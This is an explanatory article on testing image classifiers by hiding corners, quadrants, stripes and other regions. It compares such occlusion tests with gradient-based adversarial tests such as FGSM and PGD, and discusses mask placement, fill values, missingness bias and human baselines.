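# Testing image classifiers with corners and quadrants hidden, and how occlusion tests differ from adversarial tests

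## What an occlusion test and an adversarial test each measure

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as "cat" or "truck". An occlusion test measures how often the classifier still gives the right label after the tester hides part of each picture, such as a corner or a quadrant. An adversarial test measures how often the label stays right after an optimiser has searched, within a stated limit, for an alteration that makes the classifier fail. Both tests report accuracy on altered images, but the adversarial figure reflects the worst change the search found rather than a change fixed in advance.

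### Pixels, scores and accuracy

A greyscale image is a grid with one number per pixel, and a colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers mostly divide them by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. The pixel values below follow that convention except where noted. The classifier takes the whole array as input and computes one score per class, and its predicted label is the class with the highest score.

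Developers fit the classifier's parameters to a training set of labelled images, then measure its accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, on a separate test set. Accuracy on unaltered test images is called clean accuracy. The chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 10% when there are ten equally common classes. It matters more here than in ordinary testing because masking most of the image can reduce a good classifier's accuracy to chance.

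MNIST, a small dataset that recurs in this field, contains 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *THE MNIST DATABASE* that each digit was scaled to fit a box of 20×20 pixels without changing its proportions, then placed in a 28×28 field with its centre of mass in the middle. The ink can therefore cover at most 400 of the 784 pixels, and the rest are background with the value 0. Hiding a corner with a small mask filled with 0 may therefore leave the image unchanged.

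The MNIST test set is also uneven. Its first 5,000 digits, which NIST collected from Census Bureau employees, are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, which high-school students wrote. A tester who uses only the first thousand images will therefore overestimate a classifier's accuracy. Accuracy on unaltered images has long been close to 100%. LeCun and colleagues list a test error of 12% for a linear classifier and 0.95% for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from 1998.

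CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST. It consists of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The test set has exactly 1,000 images per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 10%. Each image holds 3,072 values (1,024 pixels in three colours). Unlike MNIST's digits, the photographs have no blank margin, so a mask in the corner nearly always covers part of the scene, even if only sky or grass.

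### The occlusion test

One line of arithmetic describes the hiding:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·c

Here x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. The mask m is an array of the same size, with 1 at every pixel to hide and 0 elsewhere, and c is the fill value for the hidden pixels. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. With a mid-grey fill of 0.5, a pixel of value 0.8 becomes 0.5 where m is 1 and stays at 0.8 where m is 0.

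Notation varies, which can cause mistakes when reusing code. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) multiplies the image by a mask in which 1 marks the pixels to keep, so the fill is always 0. The fill c can also be a whole picture instead of a single value. *OASIC* (2026) compares plain grey with textures such as vegetation and rubble, and the textures harmed performance more. Part of any drop in accuracy may therefore come from the mask's appearance rather than the lost pixels, an effect known as missingness bias.

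To get an occlusion score, the tester chooses a list of masks and a fill before looking at any predictions, applies each mask to each test image, and reports the share of altered images that the classifier still labels correctly. A quadrant mask, for example, is a square in one corner with sides half as long as the image's, so it hides a quarter of the pixels. Applying all four quadrant masks to 10,000 test images gives 40,000 predictions. Because the masks do not depend on the classifier, anyone can run the same list on a different model and compare the two scores directly.

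The classifier receives x′ but not m, so nothing in the input marks which pixels are real. Yilmaz (2015), in *Classification of Occluded Objects using Fast Recurrent Processing*, stresses that even finding the covered region of a photograph is difficult, whereas in most work on missing data the program is given the locations of the missing values.

### Why people run occlusion tests

The simplest reason to run an occlusion test is that cameras often see partly hidden objects. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, a 2025 paper, tests variants of CLIP, a type of model that learns from pictures paired with captions, on 18 classes of military vehicle. It uses five preset patterns: snow, rain, a sliding blackout, blacked-out bars and a grid of dropped blocks. These tests measure how well the models recognize vehicles when weather or an obstacle gets in the way, and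 none of them involves an opponent who studies the model.

Parts of an image can also be lost to scratched discs or missing packets, which Yilmaz mentions alongside objects that block the view. His experiment set the middle of CIFAR-10 images to zero, covering 11, 25, 33 or 50% of the area. He believed it was the first neural-network study to systematically examine how occlusion affects classification on a standard image dataset.

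Masks can also show which regions a classifier relies on. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether their network located the object in a photograph or relied on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network's top label was the breed for most positions of the square. When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the label changed to "tennis ball". They showed three such photographs, which demonstrate the method but are too few to establish how often a network behaves this way.

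Later work uses the procedure to map where in the image the classifier's evidence lay. The algorithm in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* computes the classifier's output on the full image and on each masked version, then credits the hidden pixels with the proportional drop. If the output falls from 0.9 to 0.3, every pixel under that mask gains 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. The algorithm produces the map by adding up the credits over many masks and dividing by their total. The masks can be coarse. *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2023) cuts the image into four equal quadrants and hides each in turn.

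Such maps explain a single prediction, whereas an occlusion test summarises a whole test set. The masking step is the same in both.

### The adversarial test

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for an image with a hardly perceptible change that makes a classifier mislabel it. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, measured by its Euclidean length, such that the classifier labels x + r as l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine.

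Their MNIST results show how much the search matters. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly. The changes that the optimiser found had a standard deviation of about 0.06, some sixteen times smaller, and left 0% correctly classified. The random noise, like a preset mask, was chosen without reference to the classifier.

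Later tests mostly fix the size of the change first and then look for the most damaging one within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state this as follows. Let S be the set of permitted changes and L the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attack problem is then

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

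where θ stands for the classifier's parameters, y for the correct label and δ for the change. The usual S lets every pixel move, but none by more than a limit ε (an "ℓ∞ bound"). This limit is the perturbation budget. An image counts as correct only if no change within the budget produces a wrong label, and the adversarial score is the share of images that pass.

Nobody can try every permitted change, so the tester runs an attack and reports the classifier's accuracy under that attack. This figure is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because a better attack may find failures that this one missed. It also depends on what the attacker is allowed to know and do, so NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An occlusion test has no attacker, so the tester doesn't need to specify these.

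**The fast gradient sign method** needs a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The method then moves every pixel by the full budget in its harmful direction:

x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this method produced error rates of 99.9% for a simple linear (softmax) classifier and 89.4% for a maxout neural network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) cautions that the method is designed to be fast rather than to find the best attack.

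Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, to explain why such a crude step works. If the weights have average size a and the image has n pixels, moving each pixel by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε·a·n. For an MNIST image and ε = 0.25, that is 0.25 × 784 × a, or 196a. A quadrant mask on the same image covers 196 pixels, none of which can change by more than 1. If the weights beneath it are of average size, the mask could also shift the score by 196a, but only if every hidden pixel changed by the full 1 in the harmful direction. A fixed fill doesn't do this, because many pixels barely change and some of the others shift the score in the helpful direction.

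**Projected gradient descent**, or PGD, repeats the step many times at a smaller size. After each step it computes a fresh gradient, and whenever a pixel has strayed outside the budget it moves that pixel back to the nearest permitted value:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the operation that brings the image back within the limit. The search usually starts from a random point within the limit, and a thorough tester restarts it several times. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST with a limit of 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they used steps of 2 with a limit of 8, both on the 0–255 scale, so no pixel changed by more than about 3% of its range.

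The extra steps make the attack much stronger. On CIFAR-10, the larger of their two ordinarily trained networks had a clean accuracy of 95.2%, which fell to 32.7% under the one-step attack and 3.5% under PGD. A copy trained on one-step examples scored 95.1% against the one-step attack and 0.0% against PGD, so it would have seemed nearly immune if only the one-step attack had been run. Accuracy under PGD also depends on the number of steps and starting points. Their most resistant MNIST network scored 93.2% against 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20. These results are from 2017, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark for evaluating defences.

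### The two tests side by side

| | Occlusion test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the change? | The tester, by a rule fixed in advance | An optimiser, guided by the classifier's errors |
| How many pixels change? | At most those under the mask (a quarter for a quadrant mask) | Usually almost all |
| By how much? | Up to the full range | No more than the budget, e.g. 0.3 on MNIST or 8/255 on CIFAR-10 |
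| Does the image lose information? | Yes, whatever lay under the mask | Little, if the budget is small |
| What is the score? | An average over the chosen masks | An estimate of the worst case |

The table describes typical cases, and the row on information depends on the budget. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attack that can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture a uniform grey, which would defeat every classifier and every person. An earlier paper reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which they attribute to a weak attack, since the paper used only the one-step method.

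The two tests differ in who chooses the change, so covering a region does not by itself make a test an occlusion test. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes "uniform" occlusion, where all hidden pixels take one value c, from "non-uniform" occlusion, where each hidden pixel may take its own value within a bound. The paper treats the second kind as a strong adversarial perturbation. Once a search picks those values, the test is adversarial, even if the result looks like a patch stuck on a photograph. Patch attacks work this way. The paper's standard of robustness is also stricter than an occlusion score, because the predicted label must stay the same for every permitted alteration. A classifier that handles three of four quadrant masks on an image scores 75% for that image in an occlusion test but fails the stricter standard.

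## Choosing which part of the image to hide

Repeating an occlusion test requires an exact description of its masks. Cen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Augmentation for Occluded Image Classification*, count two occlusions as the same pattern only if they have the same texture, shape, size and location. Shape, size and location define the mask, and texture is a property of the fill.

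They were this strict because of a test on 40 photographs from four classes. They covered the central 20% of each photograph and measured how each occluding pattern shifted the features that an 18-layer network computed. A given pattern shifted the features in a similar way, even in photographs of different classes. The sample is small, but the result suggests that testing more images with a single mask gives little information about masks elsewhere in the picture, so a tester who wants a general answer needs several masks.

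### Corners, quadrants and halves

Corner masks are the easiest to reproduce because a side length and a choice of corner describe them completely. A quadrant mask hides 25% of the image, which makes it convenient for comparing datasets with different image sizes. It measures 14×14 on MNIST (196 of 784 pixels) and 16×16 on CIFAR-10 (256 of 1,024 pixels). Masks with sides a quarter as long as the image's, 7×7 on MNIST and 8×8 on CIFAR-10, hide 6.25%.

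Masks that cover the same share of the image can hide very different shares of the object. If MNIST's 20×20 digit box sits exactly in the middle of the image, it occupies rows and columns 4–23, counting from 0. A 7×7 mask in the top-left corner covers rows and columns 0–6, so it overlaps the box only in rows and columns 4–6 and hides 9 of its 400 pixels, or 2.25%. A mask over the whole top-left quadrant covers rows and columns 0–13 and hides 100 of the 400.

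| Mask on MNIST | Pixels hidden | Share of image | Digit-box pixels hidden | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 corner | 16 | 2.0% | 0 | 0% |
| 7×7 corner | 49 | 6.25% | 9 | 2.25% |
| 10×10 corner | 100 | 12.8% | 36 | 9% |
| 14×14 corner (quadrant) | 196 | 25% | 100 | 25% |
| 14×28 half | 392 | 50% | 200 | 50% |
| 14×14 centre | 196 | 25% | 196 | 49% |

Going from the 7×7 corner to the quadrant multiplies the hidden area of the image by 4 but the hidden area of the box by 11. If a tester plots accuracy against the share of the image alone, the classifier will seem to weaken suddenly somewhere in between, when in fact the mask has only just reached the digit. A report should therefore give both the hidden fraction of the image and the hidden fraction of the object. The second is

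hidden fraction of the object = Σ(m·o) / Σo

where m is the mask, o is 1 at every pixel of the object and 0 elsewhere, and the sums run over all pixels.

On MNIST the tester can compute this exactly by setting o to 1 wherever the original image has ink. This is better than using the box, because centring by mass can leave the box a little off the middle and a narrow digit such as 1 leaves most of its box empty. CIFAR-10 doesn't include object outlines, so the tester has to draw them for a sample of images or estimate the objects' sizes. If an object fills half of a photograph, a quadrant mask may hide anywhere from none to half of the object.

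Published occlusion figures are hard to compare when it is unclear whether they are shares of the image or of the object. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition*, drew horizontal lines over 80 objects and give an occlusion ratio of about 0.25. A longer paper by the same researchers, *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), also uses horizontal lines on 80 objects but gives an occlusion factor of 0.5. The objects in the longer paper fill about half of each picture, so the two numbers could describe the same masks, with 0.25 as a share of the image and 0.5 as a share of the object, or they could describe different masks.

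Half masks hide the top, bottom, left or right half of the image. *End2End Occluded Face Recognition by Masking Corrupted Features* (2021) divides an image into K×K blocks and counts the solid rectangles that the blocks can form, plus the clean image, as (K(K+1)/2)² + 1. With K = 2, the count is 10: four quadrants, four halves, the whole image and the clean image. The quadrants and halves are the usable masks, and they make a small, complete set. With K = 4, the count is 101, which is still practical on a small dataset, whereas allowing every combination of the 16 blocks would give 65,536 patterns.

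A small corner mask hides little of a centred object, so it is mainly useful as a check. If accuracy falls sharply, the classifier is probably reacting to the background or to the look of the mask. A quadrant mask hides enough of the object to affect accuracy, and comparing the scores for the four quadrants shows which part of the object the classifier needs. Hiding half the image is a severe test, and in some images it leaves too little of the object to identify.

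### Centre squares and random positions

Photographers usually put the subject in the middle. *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* (2019) calls this "photographer bias" and notes that the main subject also tends to be clearly visible. A centre mask is therefore much harsher than a corner mask of the same area. On MNIST, moving a 14×14 square from the corner to the centre raises the share of the digit box it covers from 25% to 49%. Centre masks, which Yilmaz used on CIFAR-10, show how a classifier performs when most of the subject is hidden, but not which side of the object matters.

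A square at a random position spreads the test over the whole image, but it can hide less than its stated size. Some code picks the square's centre from all the pixels and cuts off whatever falls outside the image. For example, a 16×16 square on CIFAR-10 should hide 25% of the image, but if its centre lands in the top-left pixel, only an 8×8 piece remains inside and the mask hides 6.25%. The whole square fits for only 17 of the 32 possible positions for its centre along each axis, so just 28% of the draws hide all 256 pixels. The average over all draws is 196 pixels, or 19%.

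The obvious fix is to draw only from the 17×17 positions where the whole square fits. This keeps the size constant but concentrates the masks on the middle of the picture. Each of the four central pixels lies under 256 of the 289 possible masks (89%), while each corner pixel lies under just one. With a square this large, the "random" test is close to a centre test. Cutting squares off at the edge gives more even coverage, with 25% of draws hiding a given central pixel and 6–8% hiding a given corner pixel. Either method is defensible if it is reported along with the average number of pixels the masks actually covered. Smaller squares reduce the problem. With 8×8 squares that always fit, each central pixel lies under about 10% of the masks.

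An occluder placed between pixels also hides some pixels only partly. *OccRob* (2023), which presents a method for proving that occlusions cannot change a network's answer, allows occluders at fractional coordinates. The fraction of an image pixel that an occluding pixel covers is 1 minus the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances between them, or zero once that sum reaches 1. With an offset of a quarter of a pixel in each direction, the occluding pixel covers half of the image pixel. An ordinary occlusion test avoids partial coverage by rounding every position to whole pixels.

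### Regions chosen for their importance

A tester can also hide the parts of the image that matter most, or least, for the label. Hiding the most important region shows whether the classifier can use other evidence, while hiding the least important one, often the background, shows whether it relied on the surroundings. *Towards robustness under occlusion for face recognition* (2021) tried eight masks on faces and concluded from the results with one of them that the networks also used non-facial cues to recognise people.

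To choose what to hide, *Design of Kernels in Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2015) selected the 1–10% of pixels within a region of interest that contributed most to a network's output. It covered each with a disc of radius 5, filled with black or random colours, producing 120 sets of masked images, about 150,000 in all. Because each disc has an area of nearly 80 pixels, the masks can hide far more pixels than were selected, even after allowing for overlap.

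The paper generated masks from three networks and reported how its test models did on each set. If the masks come from another network, or from people who outlined the object, every classifier is tested on the same images. But if each classifier supplies its own masks, each gets a different set that targets its weak points. This makes the test more like an adversarial test, even though nobody has searched for errors.

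### When the mask removes the evidence for the label

An 8 differs from a 3 mainly in the strokes that close its two loops on the left, so a mask over the left half can make the two look the same. If both digits are equally common among such images, no classifier can get more than 50% of them right, and the original labels are no longer a fair target.

Hiding a single quadrant affects this pair less, because a closing stroke stays visible in the other left quadrant, but it can cause other confusions. An 8 without its lower-left quadrant can pass for a 9 with a curved tail, and an 8 without its upper-right quadrant can pass for a 6. An open-topped 4 differs from a 9 in the stroke across the top, which runs through both upper quadrants. Hiding the top half removes that stroke entirely, while hiding one upper quadrant may leave part of it visible, depending on the handwriting. Masks of the same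 size can therefore differ greatly in how many labels they make unrecoverable, and the effect depends on the class.

The same thing happens with photographs. One of the eight masks in *Towards robustness under occlusion for face recognition* covered most of the face. As expected, neither of the paper's two classifiers could give a sensible answer with that mask.

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, point out that even an optimal model may lose accuracy because occlusion removes information. A fall in accuracy therefore does not prove a defect. The usual remedy is to test people on the masked images too. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues used human accuracy to estimate what the optimal model could achieve.

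The study used images from videos in which other objects actually blocked the view, and grouped the images by how much of the object was hidden: none, up to half, or more than half. Twenty people each labelled 200 images from a pool of 552, so about seven people saw each image. The researchers excluded the two people who did worst relative to others on the same images. The other 18 scored 94.7%, 86.2% and 80.0% at the three levels. The best network, a transformer called Swin trained with blended pairs of images, scored 94.0%, 83.7% and 77.2%.

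The network lost 16.8 points between the first level and the last, and people lost 14.7, so most of the fall probably reflects harder images. Better modelling could most plausibly recover the remaining gap of about 3 points.

Human accuracy is only an estimate of the best possible accuracy, and networks can in principle exceed it. Kassaw and colleagues worried that people might confuse closely related classes, such as "bird", "parrot" and "poultry", for reasons unrelated to occlusion. They merged such classes and rescored both people and networks, but the gap between them barely changed. The human baseline also depends on the images. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2019) found that people did much better than networks on heavily hidden objects, but Kassaw and colleagues note that it used only 500 test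 images, five vehicle classes and networks that were already old.

People can't do the same task as a classifier when there are many classes. King and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, too many for anyone to keep in mind. They instead showed each participant a masked image for 150 milliseconds, then an unmasked one, and asked whether the two objects belonged to the same class. The 165 participants whose data they kept were right 93.0% of the time when the first image had no mask and 87.4% when it had black stripes. Guessing gives 50% on this task and 0.1% on the classifier's, so the two kinds of score can't be compared directly. We can still conclude from the human scores that most of the striped objects remained recognisable.

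For a small test on MNIST or CIFAR-10, a simpler check is often enough. The tester shows a random sample of masked images to a few people who have not seen the originals and lets them answer "can't tell". If most of them fail to identify an image, the tester lists it as ambiguous, then reports accuracy with and without the listed images. The people have to finish before anyone looks at the classifier's answers, because otherwise the tester may be tempted to call an image ambiguous because the classifier got it wrong.

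The wrong answers can be informative too. Tousi (2025) compared people with vision-only models and with models that combine vision and language. The combined models' errors resembled people's and were close in meaning to the right answer, while the vision-only models tended to choose particular categories regardless of the image. Labelling an ambiguous 8 as "3" is a reasonable mistake, but a classifier that labels every heavily masked digit "1" has probably stopped using the visible strokes.

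### Stripes, grids and scattered pixels

Masks that hide the same fraction of the same object can differ in the size of the pieces they hide. A quadrant hides one large piece, and scattered pixels hide many tiny ones. Stripes and grids are in between, and resemble fences, blinds and branches. They interrupt the object's outline in many places but leave some of every part visible, so they rarely hide a whole distinguishing stroke.

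Stripes let the tester set the amount hidden and the coarseness of the pattern separately. In *Enhancing CNNs robustness to occlusions with bioinspired filters for border completion*, Coutinho et al. (2025) covered MNIST digits with diagonal stripes, trying all 100 combinations of width and spacing from 1 to 10 pixels. Stripes of width w and spacing s hide roughly w/(w + s) of the image, so the patterns hide from about 9% to 91%. The ten patterns with equal width and spacing all hide about half of the image, with stripes from 1 to 10 pixels wide.

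The direction of the stripes used to hide parts of an image can also matter. King and colleagues found that most of their transformers did better under horizontal stripes than vertical ones, and generally worst under diagonal ones. Older convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters, showed no consistent order. King and colleagues suggest that direction may affect transformers because they divide the image into square patches. The test used only 80 photographs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but a report should still state the direction of its stripes.

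Kassaw and colleagues measured grain as "diffuseness", the average share of a hidden pixel's neighbours that are visible. With four neighbours counted per pixel, an isolated square block of side s has a diffuseness of 1/s, so single pixels score 1 and 16×16 blocks score about 0.06. They covered 25%, 50% or 75% of each image with blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels a side, and compared Swin with people at each setting. Swin trailed people by much more when the blocks were 4 pixels or less than when they were 8 or more. In a separate experiment, the gap was also wider for grids and slanted lines than for solid boxes that hid similar amounts, by about 9 points at the heaviest level.

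They attribute this to Swin first cutting the image into patches, typically of 4×4 pixels. A large block removes whole patches, which the network can learn to ignore, while tiny blocks damage nearly every patch. Attention maps from a related transformer fit this explanation. The human results in each experiment come from five people and about 250 images, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

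The most direct study of how the size of the hidden pieces affects accuracy is Lu's 2023 MIT thesis, *Understanding the Robustness of Vision Models and Humans to Occlusion-Based Corruptions*. Lu tested people and a range of pretrained models on images with different percentages hidden, using masks that ranged from large chunks to fine "pepper noise". When the same percentage was hidden, the models did worst with medium-sized pieces and comparatively well with large chunks and fine noise. People showed a closely similar pattern, which surprised Lu because people and models process images so differently.

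One plausible explanation is that large chunks leave other parts of the object intact, and fine noise leaves visible neighbours next to nearly every hidden pixel. Medium-sized pieces break up the parts and leave many hidden pixels without visible neighbours. Lu's follow-up experiments give this some support. Inpainting, which estimates the hidden pixels from the rest of the image, helped significantly at medium and fine grain. With large chunks it could mislead both models and people, presumably because it had to invent whole parts.

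This bears on how to interpret a low score. If inpainting restores much of the accuracy at medium grain, the visible pixels still held useful evidence that the classifier had failed to use. That is quite different from an 8 whose left half is gone. Further training on masked images also raised accuracy considerably, although Lu suspected that the retrained models relied on different features. (Lu also let a search choose the masks, which makes that part of the thesis an adversarial test.)

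An informal experiment suggests the opposite of Kassaw and colleagues' result. *How occlusion structure breaks CNN digit recognition*, an undated blog post, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits moving across a larger canvas, then hid equal shares of the frames in four ways. Independently scattered pixels did the least harm. Triangles and smooth, connected blobs did the most, because they could erase an entire stroke. The post used one small network and pooled its predictions over several frames, so it illustrates the effect but gives little evidence of its size.

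The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the same number of pixels covers a different share of images of different sizes. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, a common input size, a 16-pixel block spans a fourteenth of the width, equivalent to 2 pixels on MNIST. Even Kassaw and colleagues' largest blocks were therefore small compared with a quadrant or a blob that covers a stroke. The networks also differ, since a small convolutional network does not split the image into patches that hidden pixels could contaminate. A report should therefore give the size of the hidden pieces as a fraction of the image's side, and should not assume that the order of difficulty on one architecture holds for another.

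Quadrant masks test only the coarse end of this scale, but a tester can add a finer mask that hides the same number of pixels. For MNIST, the tester can divide each image into 49 cells of 4×4 pixels and hide the same 2×2 corner of every cell. This mask and a quadrant mask each hide 196 pixels in total, including 100 of the 400 in a centred digit box. On CIFAR-10, the same method gives 64 cells and 256 hidden pixels. If the two masks use the same fill and accuracy differs between them, the cause is the arrangement of the hidden pixels.

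## Choosing what replaces the hidden pixels

A classifier needs a number at every pixel, so a tester can't delete a region without putting other values in its place. The fill removes what was there but also adds something new, and either change may affect the classifier's output.

### Black squares on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Replacing a pixel of value x with a fill value c changes it by c − x. MNIST's background is black, so a black mask changes only the pixels with ink, and about four-fifths of the dataset's pixels have none. The result looks like a digit with a piece missing. The mask has no visible border except where it cuts through a stroke, and the classifier can't distinguish a hidden stroke from one the writer never drew.

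On CIFAR-10, the same fill produces a dark rectangle with long straight edges. Few training photographs contain anything like it, so the fill removes pixels and also adds an unfamiliar object. Grey has this effect on MNIST, where it puts a grey square on a black background.

For a single colour c, the average squared change per hidden pixel is

σ² + (μ − c)²

where μ is the mean pixel value and σ the standard deviation. On MNIST (μ ≈ 0.131, σ ≈ 0.308) this gives 0.095 for a fill equal to the mean, 0.112 for black and 0.231 for mid-grey. In CIFAR-10's red channel (μ ≈ 0.49, σ ≈ 0.25) it gives about 0.06 for the mean and 0.30 for black. The mean is always the smallest change by this measure, which is the usual argument for it, and on CIFAR-10 the argument is reasonable. On MNIST it is misleading, because the mean fill turns a perfectly blank background into a faint grey square, while black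 leaves it alone.

Testers often overlook that the effect of filling with 0 depends on when they do it. Many programs subtract the dataset's mean from each image and divide by the standard deviation before the network receives it. Filling with 0 before this step makes the hidden pixels black, a value that normalization then changes to about −0.42 on MNIST. Filling with 0 afterward sets them to the dataset mean. Two testers who both report a "zero fill" may therefore have run different tests.

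### How a ResNet and a transformer responded to the same masks

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how much of the damage comes from the fill. They compared ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They cut each photograph into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and removed more and more of them, in the same order for both networks. They painted the removed patches black for the ResNet and left them out of the input for the transformer.

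For a photograph of a flatworm, the ResNet gave a wrong answer (crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling) whether the most important patches, the least important patches or a random selection were removed. The transformer either kept "flatworm" or gave a related answer, "sea slug".

This also happened across the whole set. With a random half of the patches removed, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes. A photograph covered in scattered black squares looks something like a crossword, so the ResNet was apparently classifying the mask. Jain and colleagues named this effect missingness bias.

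The loss of evidence can't easily explain these errors. The ResNet changed its answers quickly even when the least important patches, which mostly lie in the background, were blacked out first. Jain and colleagues also used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure how close each new answer was to the old one. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new answers had little to do with the picture. When they retrained both networks on images with half of the patches missing, the ResNet became much steadier and the transformer hardly changed. The visible patches must therefore have held evidence that the original ResNet failed to use.

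The main comparison changes both the network and the method of removing patches, which are painted black for the ResNet and left out for the transformer. In an extra experiment with the patches painted black for both, the transformer showed more bias than when they were left out, but still much less than the ResNet. The type of network therefore accounts for a good part of the gap.

A quadrant mask probably causes less of this bias than a scatter of small squares that hides the same area. Jain and colleagues found the bias at every patch size they tried, up to 56×56 pixels, but it was weaker for very large patches, and a quadrant of a 224×224 photograph measures 112×112. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the ResNet again changed its answers faster than the transformer, but the experiment tested fine-grained masking, so it doesn't show how much bias a corner or quadrant mask would cause. They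 enlarged the images to 224×224 before removing 16×16 patches, so each patch covered only about 2.3 pixels of the original in each direction.

Adversarial training doesn't remove the problem either. Jain and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, and its results were similar to those of the ordinary ResNet-50.

The bias also affects the occlusion maps researchers use to explain single predictions. Jain and colleagues built such maps with LIME, which hides random sets of regions and fits a simple model to the changes in output. They made maps with eight fill colours, setting red, green and blue each to 0 or 1. For the ResNet, the most important regions under two different colours agreed hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

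### Leaving the pixels out altogether

Some networks can run without any fill. A vision transformer turns each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the tester can delete the hidden patches' tokens after the network adds the position information. Hiding a quadrant of a 224×224 image deletes 49 of the 196 tokens, and the other 147 keep their original positions.

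Deleting tokens hides exactly the intended area only if the mask follows the patch borders. Jain and colleagues deleted every token that the mask touched, which hides somewhat more than intended. For example, a 100×100 corner mask touches 7×7 patches, so it removes 12,544 pixels instead of 10,000. The tester should use mask sizes that are multiples of the patch size, or report the area actually removed. The positions of the remaining tokens also show where the gap is, so the network could in principle learn something from the mask's shape, though not from its colour.

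The filters of a convolutional network need a full grid of numbers and can't skip cells in this way. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed an approximation called layer masking, which carries the mask through the network alongside the image. In their notation m is 1 at visible cells and 0 at hidden ones, the reverse of the convention used above. A layer g becomes

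gₘ(x, m) = (g(Pad(x, m)), MaxPool(m))

Pad first clears the hidden cells. It then fills those next to the visible region with the average of their visible neighbours, fills the next ring from the cells it has just filled, and continues for as many rings as the filter is wide. As a result, the filter's input has no sudden jump at the edge of the mask. MaxPool updates the mask by marking an output cell as visible if at least one cell under the filter was visible. The next layer clears the cells that are still hidden and pads again.

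Layer masking keeps the hidden pixels out of the calculation, and the hole they leave shrinks as the image moves through the network. With a 3×3 filter that moves one cell at a time, a hole 8 cells wide in the middle of the grid closes after four layers. Towards the end, most convolutional networks average each feature over the whole grid, but layer masking averages over only the visible cells. If 12 of 49 cells are still hidden, it divides the sum by 37.

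Balasubramanian and Feizi removed random 16×16 patches from ImageNet photographs and averaged each network's accuracy over the full range of fractions hidden (the area under the accuracy curve). Where they filled the patches with grey, they used ImageNet's mean colour.

| Network | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.609 |
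| ResNet-50 trained with grey patches | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.605 |
| MobileNet-v3 (also trained with grey patches) | 0.272 | 0.621 | 0.605 |
| EfficientNet (also trained with grey patches) | 0.252 | 0.661 | 0.561 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 scored three times as high with layer masking as with black, although the same pixels were missing. The ranking of the networks also changed with the method. MobileNet was ahead of EfficientNet with black but behind it with grey. Wide ResNet-50 was far behind EfficientNet with grey but ahead of it with layer masking. A claim that one classifier handles occlusion better than another can therefore depend on how the test treats the hidden pixels.

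The three networks trained on images with grey patches performed better with a grey fill than with layer masking or any other method, presumably because they had learned to ignore the grey. For those networks, a grey test measures performance under a kind of occlusion they saw in training.

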